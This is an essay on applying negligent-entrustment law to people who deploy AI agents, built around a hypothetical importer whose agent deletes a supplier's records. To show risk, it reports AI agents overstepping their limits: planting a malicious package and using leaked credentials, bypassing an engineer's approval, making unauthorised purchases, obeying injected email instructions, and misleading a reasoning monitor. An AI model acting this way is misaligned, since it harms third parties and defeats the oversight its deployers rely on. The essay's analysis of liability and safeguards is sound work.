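Anthropic believes Haiku was producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, Haiku was not evading a restriction, and a claimant would do better to plead something like inexperience. A temporary worker with the same instructions would have known that real people read submissions to a police tip form.

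The report on these actions lacks much of what would make it useful as a driving record. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that it doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. The report shows that Claude models can act this way, which matters if a deployer calls such conduct unimaginable, but it doesn't show how often they do.

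Manipulation usually takes the form of prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in an email as an order from the deployer. In one test described in Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the browser agent deleted the user's emails without asking. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without Anthropic's new defences and 11.2% with them. Those figures describe an early product in August 2025, so they are not a reliable estimate for a current agent.

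Even an up-to-date rate would measure only how often a fixed set of attacks worked. It would not show how many attacks the importer's agent will face, or account for an attacker who keeps changing the message until one succeeds. An agent that reads only the importer's own stock list has little exposure to strangers. The same agent with an open mailbox resembles a courier who drives well but is unfit to carry valuables because he hands over parcels to anyone in uniform.

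### Why skill can raise the danger

A driver's skill usually counts in favour of the person who lent the car, but an AI agent's skill can count against the person running it, because an unskilled agent often gets stuck before it can do any damage.

In its most serious incident, Mythos 5 overcame several obstacles to plant a harmful package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most of the Python software people install. It needed an email address to register. According to Anthropic, it first tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number for an email account. A weaker model would probably have given up when that failed, but Mythos 5 found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's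 database.

The risk depends on how often an agent attempts something harmful and how often the attempt succeeds. If a clumsy agent tries to get round a restriction in 1% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, it does harm in 1 run per 1,000. A more capable agent that tries half as often but succeeds 90% of the time does harm in 4.5 runs per 1,000, which makes it more than four times as dangerous. Deployers are also likely to give the capable agent wider permissions because it is good at its job.

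### What the published rates measure

Published rates of harmful conduct differ enormously, mostly because they count different things under different conditions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 an exercise in retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. The figure may be far too high for the importer, because reordering packing tape doesn't involve attacking a network.

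Monitoring under less hostile conditions gives much smaller figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's test report published with the model), reports that under 0.01% of outputs involved attempts to circumvent restrictions and under 0.0002% involved unauthorised data transfers. It also gives a destructive rate of 18–25% in coding tasks where testers had written the start of the model's output. The small figures average over many outputs that may have offered no opportunity for harm, while the large one comes from a test built to provoke it.

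A search of past transcripts can make the rate look even smaller. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found only the four cybersecurity incidents, which comprised seven runs, or about one in 69 million. Very few of those transcripts recorded a long cybersecurity exercise with an open internet connection, so this rate is a very poor estimate of the risk in such an exercise.

Monitoring can also miss failures. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. By contrast, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog presents case studies designed to find failures, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change. These studies show that a failure is possible, but any frequency figures from them would reflect the scenarios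 the researchers chose.

### How small risks add up over a long run

An agent that seems safe at each step may still be unsafe to leave running. If the chance of a harmful act at one step is *p*, the chance of getting through that step safely is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* independent steps is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one harmful act is whatever remains:

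1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance of harm per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the importer's agent wakes every hour and takes 40 steps each time, it will pass 1,000 steps early on its second day. The system card gives a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 completions for circumventing restrictions. At that rate, counting each step as one completion, the agent would have nearly a one-in-ten chance of a harmful act in its first 1,000 steps and about a 63% chance after ten days or so.

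The same arithmetic limits what a deployer can prove with a trial. Suppose the importer watches 1,000 steps and sees nothing wrong. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of harm after *n* clean trials could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which here is 3 in 1,000. An agent with that rate has a 95% chance of doing harm at least once in its next 1,000 steps. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, he would need about 30,000 clean steps.

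Real steps are not independent, however. Reading a stock list carries little risk, while a refused login may prompt an agent to look for a way around it. Mistakes also cluster, because a false conclusion stays in the text that later steps rely on. If each run has 1,000 steps, and one run in 100 contains ten harmful acts while the other 99 contain none, the average is still 1 harmful act per 10,000 steps, but only 1% of runs do any harm, compared with 9.5% in the table.

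That is better news for a deployer with one agent than for one with fifty copies, because if the copies share a fault and meet the same situation, many of them may fail together, as the four runs of Opus 4.7 did. A court should use the formula to see why length matters, and be suspicious of an expert who presents its result as the actual probability of an accident.

### Autonomy levels as a partial guide

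*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes sorting agents into five levels by how much they do without a person. At levels 1 and 2, an agent performs narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and liability stays largely with the user, which in the brief includes the deployer. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to shift towards developers and integrators. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention, and developers and providers bear more of the liability. The proposal borrows from British law on self-driving vehicles, which shifts responsibility away from the person in the car once the vehicle is driving itself.

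The brief's questions help in judging fitness, including who decides when the agent acts, who decides how it completes the task, and whether it works in a closed system or on the open web. But an agent's autonomy level measures how much it does alone, not how well it does it. An agent that adjusts an infusion pump may be unfit for its task at level 2, while one that picks background music for a shop may be fit at level 5.

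Agents also differ from vehicles in who sets the level of autonomy. A passenger cannot make an ordinary car drive itself, but the importer may be able to move his agent from level 2 to level 5 by switching off approvals. It would be odd if that reduced his responsibility. For entrustment purposes, a higher level is better treated as a reason to demand stronger evidence of fitness. If a clerk who reviews each step would catch nine harmful acts in ten, removing him raises the rate of uncaught harmful acts from 1 in 10,000 steps to 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one such act rises from 9.5% to 63%, as the table shows.

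### Fitness for this task with these permissions

To judge fitness, a court needs to decide whether the importer's agent was fit to tidy order records with the power to delete them. That is a much smaller question than whether the model is safe in general, which a court probably couldn't decide. Anthropic itself says that building tests that give a representative picture of how a system behaves once deployed is an open research problem.

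The court could start with the worst harm the permissions allowed, which in the supplier's case is the loss of every shared record. It could then look for evidence of that kind of act by the same version of the model, under similar instructions and safeguards. The agent's own logs would usually deserve the most weight, followed by trials on a copy of the ordering site, incidents at other companies with comparable permissions, and general benchmark scores. The court would also have to consider how many steps the agent was going to take, and whether anyone or anything would stop a harmful step before it took effect.

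Judging an agent's fitness would also require a standard of comparison. Human clerks sometimes delete the wrong records, and the law does not treat every clerk who makes mistakes as unfit. The obvious comparison is with a reasonably competent person doing the same job, but it should cover the whole job, not just a single step. If an agent has a clerk's error rate but does a month of the clerk's work in a morning, it also makes a month's worth of mistakes in that morning.

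An expert can restart an AI agent from a point just before the harmful step, run it many times and count how often it does the same thing, which is impossible with a human driver. Anthropic used this method, called resampling, on an internal research model that had broken into other organisations' accounts. In the original run, the model concluded that its environment was real and stopped. In most of the reruns it continued attacking, so a judge who saw only the original log would have thought it safer than it was. Resampling works only if the developer has kept that version of the model and the log is complete enough to recreate the information the agent had at that point.

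On this approach, the Philadelphia tip reflects the job Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 more than the quality of the model. The model had to invent tasks on random live websites and could submit forms to whoever ran them. It might have been fit for the same work if form submission had been blocked.

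## Showing what the deployer knew and could foresee

An expert who reruns the importer's agent after the deletion may be able to prove that it was never fit to have the login. But that doesn't prove the importer knew this when he handed the login over. Entrustment law has three tests of a lender's knowledge, and a plaintiff with the same facts can win under one test but lose under another.

### Three standards of knowledge

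The strictest of the three tests, actual knowledge, requires that the lender knew the borrower was unfit. The Restatement's "reason to know" test depends on facts the lender already had. The third test, "should know" (or "should have known"), is the only one that creates a duty to find out whether the borrower is unfit, as Viorst (2018) explains in *Negligent Entrustment of Guns and Other Dangerous Instrumentalities*.

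Georgia's courts have required actual knowledge. In *Carolina Cable Contractors v. Hattaway* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 1997), Mark Hattaway had been drinking earlier in the night and was driving his employer's truck home in the early hours with his children when he dozed off and rolled it, injuring them. He testified that his employer knew he drank on its premises and had beer cans in the vehicle. A local convenience store had also told the employer that some staff bought beer when they fuelled the company trucks, and the employer had done nothing about it. The employer still defeated the entrustment claim without a trial, because the court thought this evidence showed at most that the employer should have known Hattaway drove after drinking.

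A Georgia claimant can prove actual knowledge with circumstantial evidence, but the owner has no general duty to investigate. In *Worthen v. Whitehead* (1990), the owner's failure to question the driver made no difference. *Taylor v. Duren* mentions an exception for lenders who have a separate legal duty to check a driver's qualifications, as trucking companies do under federal rules. Georgia's test may be less strict now. The Atlanta Injury Law Blog quotes a 2015 decision in which the state's Supreme Court set out section 390, which includes the words "reason to know".

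Kansas uses a "reason to know" standard. In *Shirley v. Glass* (2013), a convicted felon who could not legally buy a gun went to a gun and pawn shop with his grandmother. She bought a shotgun, and he used it to kill his son and himself. The boy's mother argued that the shop had reason to know who the gun was really for, and the Kansas Supreme Court let her negligence case against the shop continue. Her argument relied on what happened at the shop's counter, so it did not require the shop to have researched the family.

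Everytown Law (2024), which represents victims of gun violence, relied on similar signs in a Minnesota brief about a customer who killed himself with a pistol from a shop. Everytown alleged that the shop handed him the pistol just after he had walked in and out of the gun department several times, looking anxious and confused.

Even in California, where the test is what the owner should have known, the duty to investigate has limits. In *Osborn v. Hertz Corp.* (1988), Hertz rented a car to a sober customer with a valid licence without checking his record, which included drunk driving. He later crashed the car while drunk. The state's Court of Appeal ruled for Hertz because nothing about the customer had called for an investigation. The fuel sellers in *West* faced a similar test but had a much weaker excuse, because their customer was visibly drunk.

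### Proof against a deployer

Suppose the importer's agent had deleted records without being asked a month before it deleted the supplier's. The likely answers under each test are roughly these:

| What the supplier can prove | Actual knowledge | Reason to know | Should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The importer read an alert about the first deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The alert reached him, but he never opened it | Not without more | Arguable | Probably |
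| The deletion appeared only in a log he never read | No | Probably not | Yes, if a reasonable deployer would have checked |
| The vendor's manual described the fault, but he never opened it | No | Arguable | Probably |
| A trade magazine reported the fault in the same version | Only if he read it | Only if he read it | Depends on his line of work |

A vendor's warning is stronger evidence of what the importer knew or could foresee if it describes the specific fault. "AI can make mistakes" appears on so many products that he would learn almost nothing about his own agent from it. But if he clicked past the sentence "This version may delete files when it cannot complete a task," and that fault later caused the loss, he will probably find it hard to persuade a jury that he had no reason to know about it.

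Ignored alerts are strong evidence, but less so when the deployer also received many trivial ones. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes "alert fatigue", in which people who must frequently override warnings pay less attention to important ones. He would slightly relax the standard of care for some deployers who oversee repetitive tasks. An importer who missed one serious alert among 400 trivial ones has a better excuse than one who received two alerts and opened neither.

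In a company, the person who reads the alert may not be the person who gave the agent its login. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, so a warning to the IT manager would probably count as a warning to the company. The law is less clear if the company assigns another AI agent to read the alerts, because software is not a legal agent whose knowledge automatically passes to the company. A claimant might then need to rely on the "should have known" test and argue that a careful company would have arranged for a person to see serious warnings.

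An alert that arrived after the importer handed over the login does not show what he knew when he handed it over. The supplier would have to argue, as Doe does against OpenAI, that the importer kept entrusting the login for as long as he left it active. That argument seems fair when he could have revoked the login in a minute.

### Knowing that agents sometimes misbehave

By late 2026 few deployers could credibly claim that they had never heard of an AI agent misbehaving. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* alone describes an agent that published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code, and an Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, although its task did not require it. But courts usually want evidence that the defendant knew about the particular driver. The employer in the Georgia case had heard that some of its staff bought beer on their fuel stops, and that did not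 prove it knew about Hattaway.

The families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 met the same problem when they sued over the rifle used there. They argued that selling a military-style weapon to civilians was itself negligent entrustment. According to The Truth About Guns, a pro-gun blog, the trial judge refused to recognise "a class as broad as civilians" as unfit. A professor who had co-written a brief signed by many tort scholars argued in a piece for Stanford Law School that the judge was wrong to reject the theory out of hand. Connecticut's Supreme Court also rejected the entrustment claim in 2019, though it let the families sue over how the defendants had marketed the rifle.

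Courts accept knowledge about a class of people when nearly everyone in it is unfit. Viorst describes a 1920 Colorado case, *Dickens v. Barnham*, in which an eight-year-old boy shot someone with a rifle. The court upheld a judgment against his father, who had done nothing to keep the gun away from the children in the house. The plaintiff didn't have to show that this boy had a history of careless shooting, because eight-year-olds in general shouldn't have rifles.

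AI agents as a class seem more like civilians than eight-year-olds, because they vary too much in ability, safeguards and permissions for general news about them to prove that a particular agent was unfit to manage orders. A report about the same version doing similar work is much better evidence. Copies of a model share their weights, so such a report is more like evidence about the driver than about his colleagues.

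General knowledge still helps a claimant in a "should have known" state. It is a good reason why the importer should have tested his agent before giving it the power to delete a supplier's records, though it may not prove that the agent was unfit.

### How specifically the deployer must foresee the harm

Even a deployer who knew about a fault can say that he never expected *this* harm. The supplier could describe what the importer should have foreseen in several ways:

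- An AI agent might do something harmful.
- An agent with permission to delete records might delete some that people still need.
- This agent would misread an invoice on a Tuesday and delete the March orders.

Nearly every accident would be foreseeable if a court described it broadly enough, and almost no accident would be if the court described it in full detail. Lawyers argue about how specific the description should be.

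Most American courts do not require foresight of the exact injury to find someone careless. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) repeats an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

At the later stage of proximate cause, courts look more closely at what happened. Viorst gives two Colorado examples. In *Walcott v. Total Petroleum*, a petrol station sold a man a cup of petrol, which he threw over someone and set alight. The court held that the station could not reasonably have foreseen this. In a case over the Columbine school shooting, a federal court held that private sellers could be liable for supplying guns to the young killers. The sellers knew the buyers were minors and had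 shown them how to saw off a shotgun barrel. What a seller knows about a buyer therefore affects which harms the seller can foresee, as well as whether the seller should have made the sale.

Herbosch would use the middle description for deployers. He argues that negligence requires only that the *category* of harm be foreseeable, and that everyone can foresee an AI agent making errors. In his view, current systems have specific tasks, so the harm their errors will cause is usually easy to identify.

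In this example, the importer is a novice who set up his agent from an online guide, and his neighbour is a consultant who builds agents for a living. Each gives an identical agent the same power over a shared ordering site, and each agent deletes a supplier's records. Herbosch's test covers both deployers, because even a novice can see that an agent with permission to delete records might delete the wrong ones.

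The test separates the importer from the consultant when the harm is further from the agent's task. Suppose the agent cannot find a delivery date and breaks into a haulage company's server to get it. The importer could fairly say that he associated stock-keeping with wrong orders and missed payments, not with computer intrusion. The consultant, who has read about agents attacking real companies during tests, would struggle to say the same. Herbosch accepts that greater autonomy could one day make even the category of harm unpredictable. But each widely reported incident makes another category easier for later deployers to foresee.

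Gabriel Weil takes a similar position on developers. As Abungu summarises it, Weil would have judges hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if nobody could have anticipated the specific harm. He applies this test at the proximate-cause stage. If a court extended it to deployers, it would help the supplier most in the break-in example, provided the court described the risk as an agent getting round a restriction. If the court described the risk as an agent mishandling orders, the importer would probably still escape liability. Neither approach includes a method for choosing between those descriptions, and much of the argument in a real case would be about that choice.

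### Abungu's argument from design choices

These writers say that unpredictability should not defeat a negligence claim, but Abungu thinks they don't fully explain why the law should make foreseeability *easier* to prove. His explanation is that developers created the unpredictability themselves.

Abungu begins with abstraction, which in computing means describing a component by its inputs, its outputs and how they are related. An engineer designing a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the water comes from. Abungu argues that AI developers also choose what to leave out. They use models with billions of parameters because these are more accurate, although people cannot easily explain what such models do. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward but not how the model should earn it. Because developers give up some ability to predict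 what the model will do in return for better performance, he thinks it would be unfair to let them use that unpredictability as a defence.

Abungu argues that even if opacity is a property of complex systems, building something so complex despite known risks is still a choice. He answers the objection that the whole industry builds models this way by noting that courts have sometimes found an entire industry's custom careless. The second argument is sound, but the first is less convincing because the more transparent methods he mentions, such as simple decision trees, could not run an importer's ordering from a one-line goal. The developer's choice may have been whether to build an open-ended agent at all, which seems to support strict liability more than a looser test of foresight.

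His proposal has three parts:

1. Courts should leave the law alone where it already treats claimants favourably. Oregon's courts, for instance, effectively presume foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty.
2. Where judges decide duty from the detailed facts of each case, as in New York, they should use a broad category instead. Any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's autonomous agent would count as foreseeable at this stage. States such as Iowa and Nebraska, which presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat it, should allow that only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security.
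3. Juries should go on examining the facts closely when they decide breach and proximate cause, so a careful developer could still win.

In Abungu's main example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer might get the case dismissed by arguing that nobody could have anticipated this particular scheduling error. Under Abungu's rule, the case would reach a jury, which would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

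Little of this applies to the importer. Abungu limits his proposal to personal injury and excludes purely economic loss, but the supplier's loss is a week of sales. The importer also didn't choose the model's architecture. Finally, the proposal changes the law on duty, which a judge decides. A dispute over what a lender knew usually concerns breach, which the proposal leaves unchanged. A claimant suing a deployer could therefore use Abungu's argument to avoid early dismissal and still lose for lack of evidence about what the deployer knew.

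The reasoning behind the proposal does extend to deployers who themselves make an agent less predictable. If the consultant chose a vague goal over a fixed list of steps, removed the approval stage to save time and turned off logging to save storage, it would be odd to let him argue that nobody could have known what the agent would do. The argument is weaker against the novice who accepted the default settings, because he made fewer such choices, but it still applies to any safeguard he deliberately switched off.

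### The case for protecting inexperienced users

Pearson, in *Whodunit?* (2026), would protect most end users from negligence claims altogether. He argues that even the people who build AI models do not fully understand them, so the law shouldn't expect an ordinary user to. If users feared lawsuits, they would avoid many harmless uses along with dangerous ones. He would instead place liability on the developer, or the company that marketed the model, because developers can target their safeguards more precisely.

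Under his "negligence shield", a claimant would have to prove that the user was at least reckless, meaning that the possibility of the wrongful act crossed the user's mind and the user ignored it. The claimant could remove the shield by proving any of the following:

- The user had technical expertise in AI.
- The same model had already committed similar wrongs under that user's supervision.
- The user deliberately chose a model obviously designed to be dangerous.

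The consultant would lose the shield at once because of his expertise. The importer would keep it until his agent's first bad deletion, and after that he would be in much the same position as a lender in an ordinary entrustment case. Pearson accepts constructive knowledge of the earlier wrong and gives notification as one way to prove it. The importer might therefore lose the shield because of an alert he never opened, while Georgia's actual-knowledge rule would still protect him.

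Pearson's sympathy for users is easier to share because he concentrates on chatbots and image generators. One of his examples is an elderly blogger who unknowingly publishes a story that an AI made up. Someone who gives an agent a bank login and leaves it running overnight has taken a more deliberate risk, and can see that risk without understanding neural networks. The shield might also disappear quickly. Pearson says a developer could remove it by making users take a tutorial on the model's dangers, and a developer that would otherwise have to pay has a strong reason to require one.

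*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues more narrowly that an agent may never have behaved dangerously before, and that a user can hardly know it is dangerous if its misbehaviour is "random and sporadic". This is a good defence for the importer if the fault had never appeared in his logs, in the vendor's warnings or in reports he could reasonably have seen.

The consultant's defence that he couldn't predict the failure is weaker once anyone has told him about the fault. Someone who lends a car to a friend with uncontrolled epilepsy cannot predict when the next seizure will come, but he knows enough not to lend the car. The consultant is in a similar position if he has read the developer's published failure rates and knows how small risks add up over many runs. He then knows that one of the runs will probably go wrong, even though he can't say which.

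Negligence law already treats the two men differently, though it is less lenient toward the novice than Pearson would like. Courts generally hold beginners, such as learner drivers, to the standard of a reasonable person, and they take account of any special knowledge a defendant has. The same line in a log might give the consultant reason to know about a fault but mean nothing to a reasonable importer. The importer could not, however, excuse himself by saying that he never reads warnings.

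### The reward for not looking

A test based on knowledge can favour the deployer who avoids learning anything. Suppose a trial on a copy of the ordering site would cost the importer $300 and reveal that his agent deletes records it shouldn't. Blocking deletions would cost another $200. Without the block, there is a 10% chance that the supplier loses $20,000, an expected loss of $2,000, so spending $500 to prevent it is worthwhile.

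Under an actual-knowledge rule, the importer can skip the trial, pay nothing and leave the supplier with the risk. If he runs the trial, he learns about the fault and must pay for the block or face liability. A "reason to know" rule has much the same effect, because it requires him to heed only the facts he already has. Under "should have known", skipping the trial exposes him to the $2,000 expected loss, so spending the $500 is cheaper. These figures assume that the trial would certainly find the fault and that the supplier would sue and win, so the real incentive is weaker. The importer also has some reason to run the trial for his own sake, since the agent might delete his records too.

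Georgia courts dealt with a similar problem in a case that the federal Eleventh Circuit recounts. A shop sold alcohol to a minor without asking for identification, and the minor later caused a car accident. The clerk testified that she did not remember the sale and had never knowingly sold alcohol to a minor. The trial judge ruled for the shop because nobody had shown actual knowledge, but the Georgia Supreme Court reversed. Under the trial judge's ruling, a shop could have protected itself by never asking customers their age.

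Pearson's proposal has a similar flaw. It denies legal protection to deployers with expertise, so a deployer who takes a course on AI safety loses protection that an untrained competitor keeps.

Courts can deal with the worst cases without changing the test. If the importer switched off his alerts the day after the first deletion, a jury might infer that he knew what they would show. That inference doesn't help against a deployer who never thought about the matter, and there are probably many more of those.

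A duty to inquire would cover them, but it needs limits. The importer's agent takes 40 steps an hour, or 960 a day. Reading a full day's log at 15 seconds a step would take four hours, which would cancel much of the agent's benefit. Checking only deletions, payments and refused logins might mean reading 20 entries in five minutes. The importer could reasonably do that every day, and if he had, he would have seen the first deletion a month before the supplier lost anything.

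The duty to run a trial should also depend on the agent's permissions. An agent that only drafts letters for the importer to send may need no trial, while one that can delete another firm's records should be tested on a copy of the site. A novice who cannot run the trial himself could pay someone to do it, or leave deletion switched off. Trials would cost small firms more relative to their size, and some would decide not to use an agent for that job. That may be the right result when the agent has power over other people's records, but requiring a trial for every hobbyist's calendar assistant would be hard to justify.

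Even with a duty to inquire, deployers would still have a reason to avoid testing. Tests create a written record, and a claimant will quote the one worrying result out of fifty. Courts could reduce this deterrent by giving substantial weight to how the deployer responded to the result. If the importer found the fault, blocked deletions and tested again, his records should help him, even if the agent later found another way to delete the orders.

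## Deciding whether the handover and supervision were reasonable

Entrustment law developed around the single act of handing something over, and courts disagree about what duties a lender has after that. An importer who learns that his agent deletes records can usually cancel its login from his phone, while someone who lends a car and later learns that the borrower drinks may have no idea where the car is.

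### Taking back control

The leading case for a continuing duty is the Colorado Supreme Court's *Casebolt v. Cowan* (1992). William Cowan ran a construction company and lent a company car to a sober employee, Lindel Casebolt, for a day's work out of town. The job finished at about noon. Cowan saw Casebolt drink one beer at the site and another at lunch, then go to the bar for more. Cowan left at about one o'clock without mentioning the car. At about 6:30 p.m. Casebolt, by then drunk, drove into oncoming traffic, and he later died of his injuries. A co-worker swore that Cowan had once said Casebolt was a "wild man" after a few beers, which Cowan disputed.

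Casebolt's widow argued that Cowan should have ended the loan at the restaurant, not that he was careless to make it. The majority agreed that a lender who learns of an unreasonable risk must take reasonable steps to end the loan if he still has the legal right and ability to do so. It considered the burden small because Cowan could have withdrawn his permission and asked for the keys. It sent the case back to the trial court because the parties disagreed about what Cowan knew when he left.

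Justice Vollack, dissenting, thought entrustment concerns only what the lender knows at handover. He pointed out that the majority had cited no other state with such a duty, and he feared the duty would extend a lender's liability indefinitely. Chief Justice Rovira objected that people who lend cars in good faith would have to worry about a borrower's later drinking, and that Casebolt was responsible for his own death.

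Most of this is less persuasive in a claim against a deployer. The supplier did nothing to cause its own loss, and the importer can end his exposure at any time. Vollack's point about precedent is harder to answer, and a claimant outside Colorado may have to persuade a court to recognise the duty for the first time.

Maryland's rule is much worse for people hurt by cars, but it might not be worse for the supplier. In *Broadwater v. Dorsey* (1997), a mother bought a sports car and transferred it to her adult son, although both parents knew about his drug addiction and driving record. Eight months later he crossed the centre line and seriously injured another driver. Maryland's highest court ruled for the parents because they no longer had the right to control the car or their son when he crashed. The court limited the earlier Maryland case that Justice Mahady relied on in Vermont to parents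 of minor children. Unlike those parents, the importer still has control when the harm occurs. But the Maryland rule only makes control necessary for liability. It doesn't settle whether a lender must act on what he learns later.

If two business partners both administer an agent, either might say in defense that the other could have switched it back on. A California appeal court rejected a similar excuse from a father who co-owned his son's car, according to Porter Simon's *There Are Risks When Allowing Others to Drive Your Car*, but a Maryland court accepted it from a wife who co-owned her husband's car.

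The Colorado duty also begins only when the lender has the relevant information. Nobody suggested that Cowan should have gone back to the bar to check how much the borrower was drinking. A duty to keep checking an agent would have to come from ordinary negligence, or from a "should have known" test applied for as long as the agent runs.

Once the importer does learn of a bad deletion, he should act faster than a car lender. The crash happened five and a half hours after Cowan left. At 40 steps an hour, the importer's agent would take 220 steps in that time. He should normally pause the agent before investigating, because leaving stock unordered for an evening does little harm. But switching off an agent that controls an infusion pump could hurt the patient if no nurse is ready to take over.

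Pausing the agent may not be enough. If its schedule restarts it an hour later, or its helpers have copies of the login, the importer has withdrawn only part of the access he gave. Switching the agent back on after a repair is a new handover, and a court can judge it by everything he has learned since the first.

### The deployer's choices

The defendant in *Dixon v Bell* had the priming removed from his gun, but that precaution wasn't enough. A deployer has many more precautions available, and a claimant will usually argue that the deployer should have taken the one that would have prevented the loss.

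| Choice | Risk it lowers | What it costs | How its absence would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent | Faults already known in a product or version | Time spent comparing, perhaps a dearer product | No notes on alternatives; published warnings that nobody opened |
| Which task | Harm from work the agent does badly | Staff go on doing that work | An instruction as loose as "sort out the orders" |
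| Permissions | The size of the worst possible harm | Set-up time, and more jobs the agent can't finish | Account settings that include powers the task never needed |
| Spending and action limits | The damage one mistake can do before it stops | Some legitimate orders wait | Fifty payments in an hour on the bank statement |
| Approval before irreversible acts | Permanent loss | Staff time and delay | A log with no pause between the agent's request and the deletion |
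| Testing in a copy of the system | Faults that nobody has yet noticed | Building the copy and running the trials | No test results from before the agent went live |
| Logs | Repetition of a fault that nobody could otherwise trace | Storage, and private data to protect | Gaps, or no way to reconstruct the event |
| Alerts | Delay in noticing | False alarms | Weeks between the first bad deletion and anyone's reaction |
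| A way to stop it | Harm after somebody has noticed | Set-up, and someone on call | Emails in which staff hunt for a password while the agent carries on |

A deployer can pick a good agent and still give it unsuitable work. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats the choice of task as part of the standard of care. The paper records discussions among more than 20 members of the country's legal community, whom IMDA brought together. They generally thought that people fall short of reasonable care if they put too few safeguards on the things they control, and that for deployers this could include choosing the wrong use. They also admitted that it is hard to say how many safeguards are enough.

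Whether permissions and limits were reasonable depends largely on who enforces them. An instruction not to delete anything works only if the agent obeys it, while a login without the power to delete doesn't rely on the agent's obedience. One member of the IMDA group described an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval and released the fix.

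Built-in safeguards can fail in the same way. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his authorisation. OpenAI had designed the agent to ask before irreversible actions such as payments, but the reporter had logged it into his grocery account and it did not ask. A prepaid card with a $20 balance would have stopped the purchase whether or not the agent asked.

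An agent may need the site's permission as well as the account holder's. In March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while a lawsuit continued. As Frankfurt Kurnit explains, the court reasoned that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The case, now on appeal, concerns computer-access law, not negligence, but a deployer who ignores a site's ban on agents will find it harder to argue that the handover was reasonable. The importer could have asked the supplier whether it objected to an agent on their shared site.

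Some acts can be made reversible, which reduces the need to approve them beforehand. The IMDA paper describes a hypothetical company that reviews its agent's purchases once a week and negotiates a right to cancel any of them within that week. Backups similarly allow deleted records to be restored. Neither measure helps if the agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor.

Testing the agent on a copy of the ordering site is the best way to find a fault before it does harm. LatticeFlow AI, a company that has turned Singapore's guidance into a checklist, recommends repeated trials in realistic conditions, including checks that the agent picks the right tools and recovers from errors. Testing on a copy will still miss some dangers, such as a malicious email from a stranger.

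Logs, alerts and a stop button do little to prevent an agent's first bad act, so a claimant harmed only by that act may struggle to show that their absence mattered. Their absence matters much more to a second victim, because they could have helped the operator stop the agent after the first act. Deliberately deleting logs once a lawsuit is likely is worse than never having kept them, because a court may let the jury assume that the logs contained evidence against the operator.

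If the importer repairs the system after the supplier's loss, American evidence rules generally stop the supplier from using that repair to prove that the importer had been careless. But if the importer made a repair after the first deletion and before the supplier's loss, the supplier can use it to show that the importer knew about the fault and perhaps that he repaired it poorly.

### Approval by someone who always says yes

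Human approval of every dangerous act is strong evidence of care only if the approver took the time to check each request and had enough information to do so. A clerk who spends three seconds on each of 400 daily requests gives them 20 minutes in total and can't have checked much. If the screen shows only "Allow this action?", even a conscientious clerk has nothing to check.

Poor supervision often shows up in the approval log. LatticeFlow AI suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. Few refusals may mean that the reviewer is rubber-stamping, and very short reviews may point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Neither figure is conclusive. For example, a reviewer of a very reliable agent should rarely refuse anything.

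A better test is to include some requests that the clerk should refuse. If the importer plants 20 bad deletion requests over a month and the clerk approves 18, the approval step catches one bad request in ten. The importer then knows that his main safeguard barely works, and he has to improve it or stop relying on it.

Careless approval can also help the claimant. If the agent displayed "Delete 212 orders from March?" and the importer's clerk clicked yes, the supplier no longer has to argue about whether software counts as a driver, because a person authorised the deletion, probably carelessly.

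Fewer and better requests would make approval more convincing. The IMDA group discussed graduated oversight, in which people monitor routine, low-risk work and look into exceptions, while significant decisions wait for a human's approval. The importer might let the agent reorder packing tape without approval but require the clerk to approve any deletion, with the affected records shown on the screen. The clerk could then spend two minutes on each of ten requests a day in the same 20 minutes.

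### Weighing the cost of a precaution

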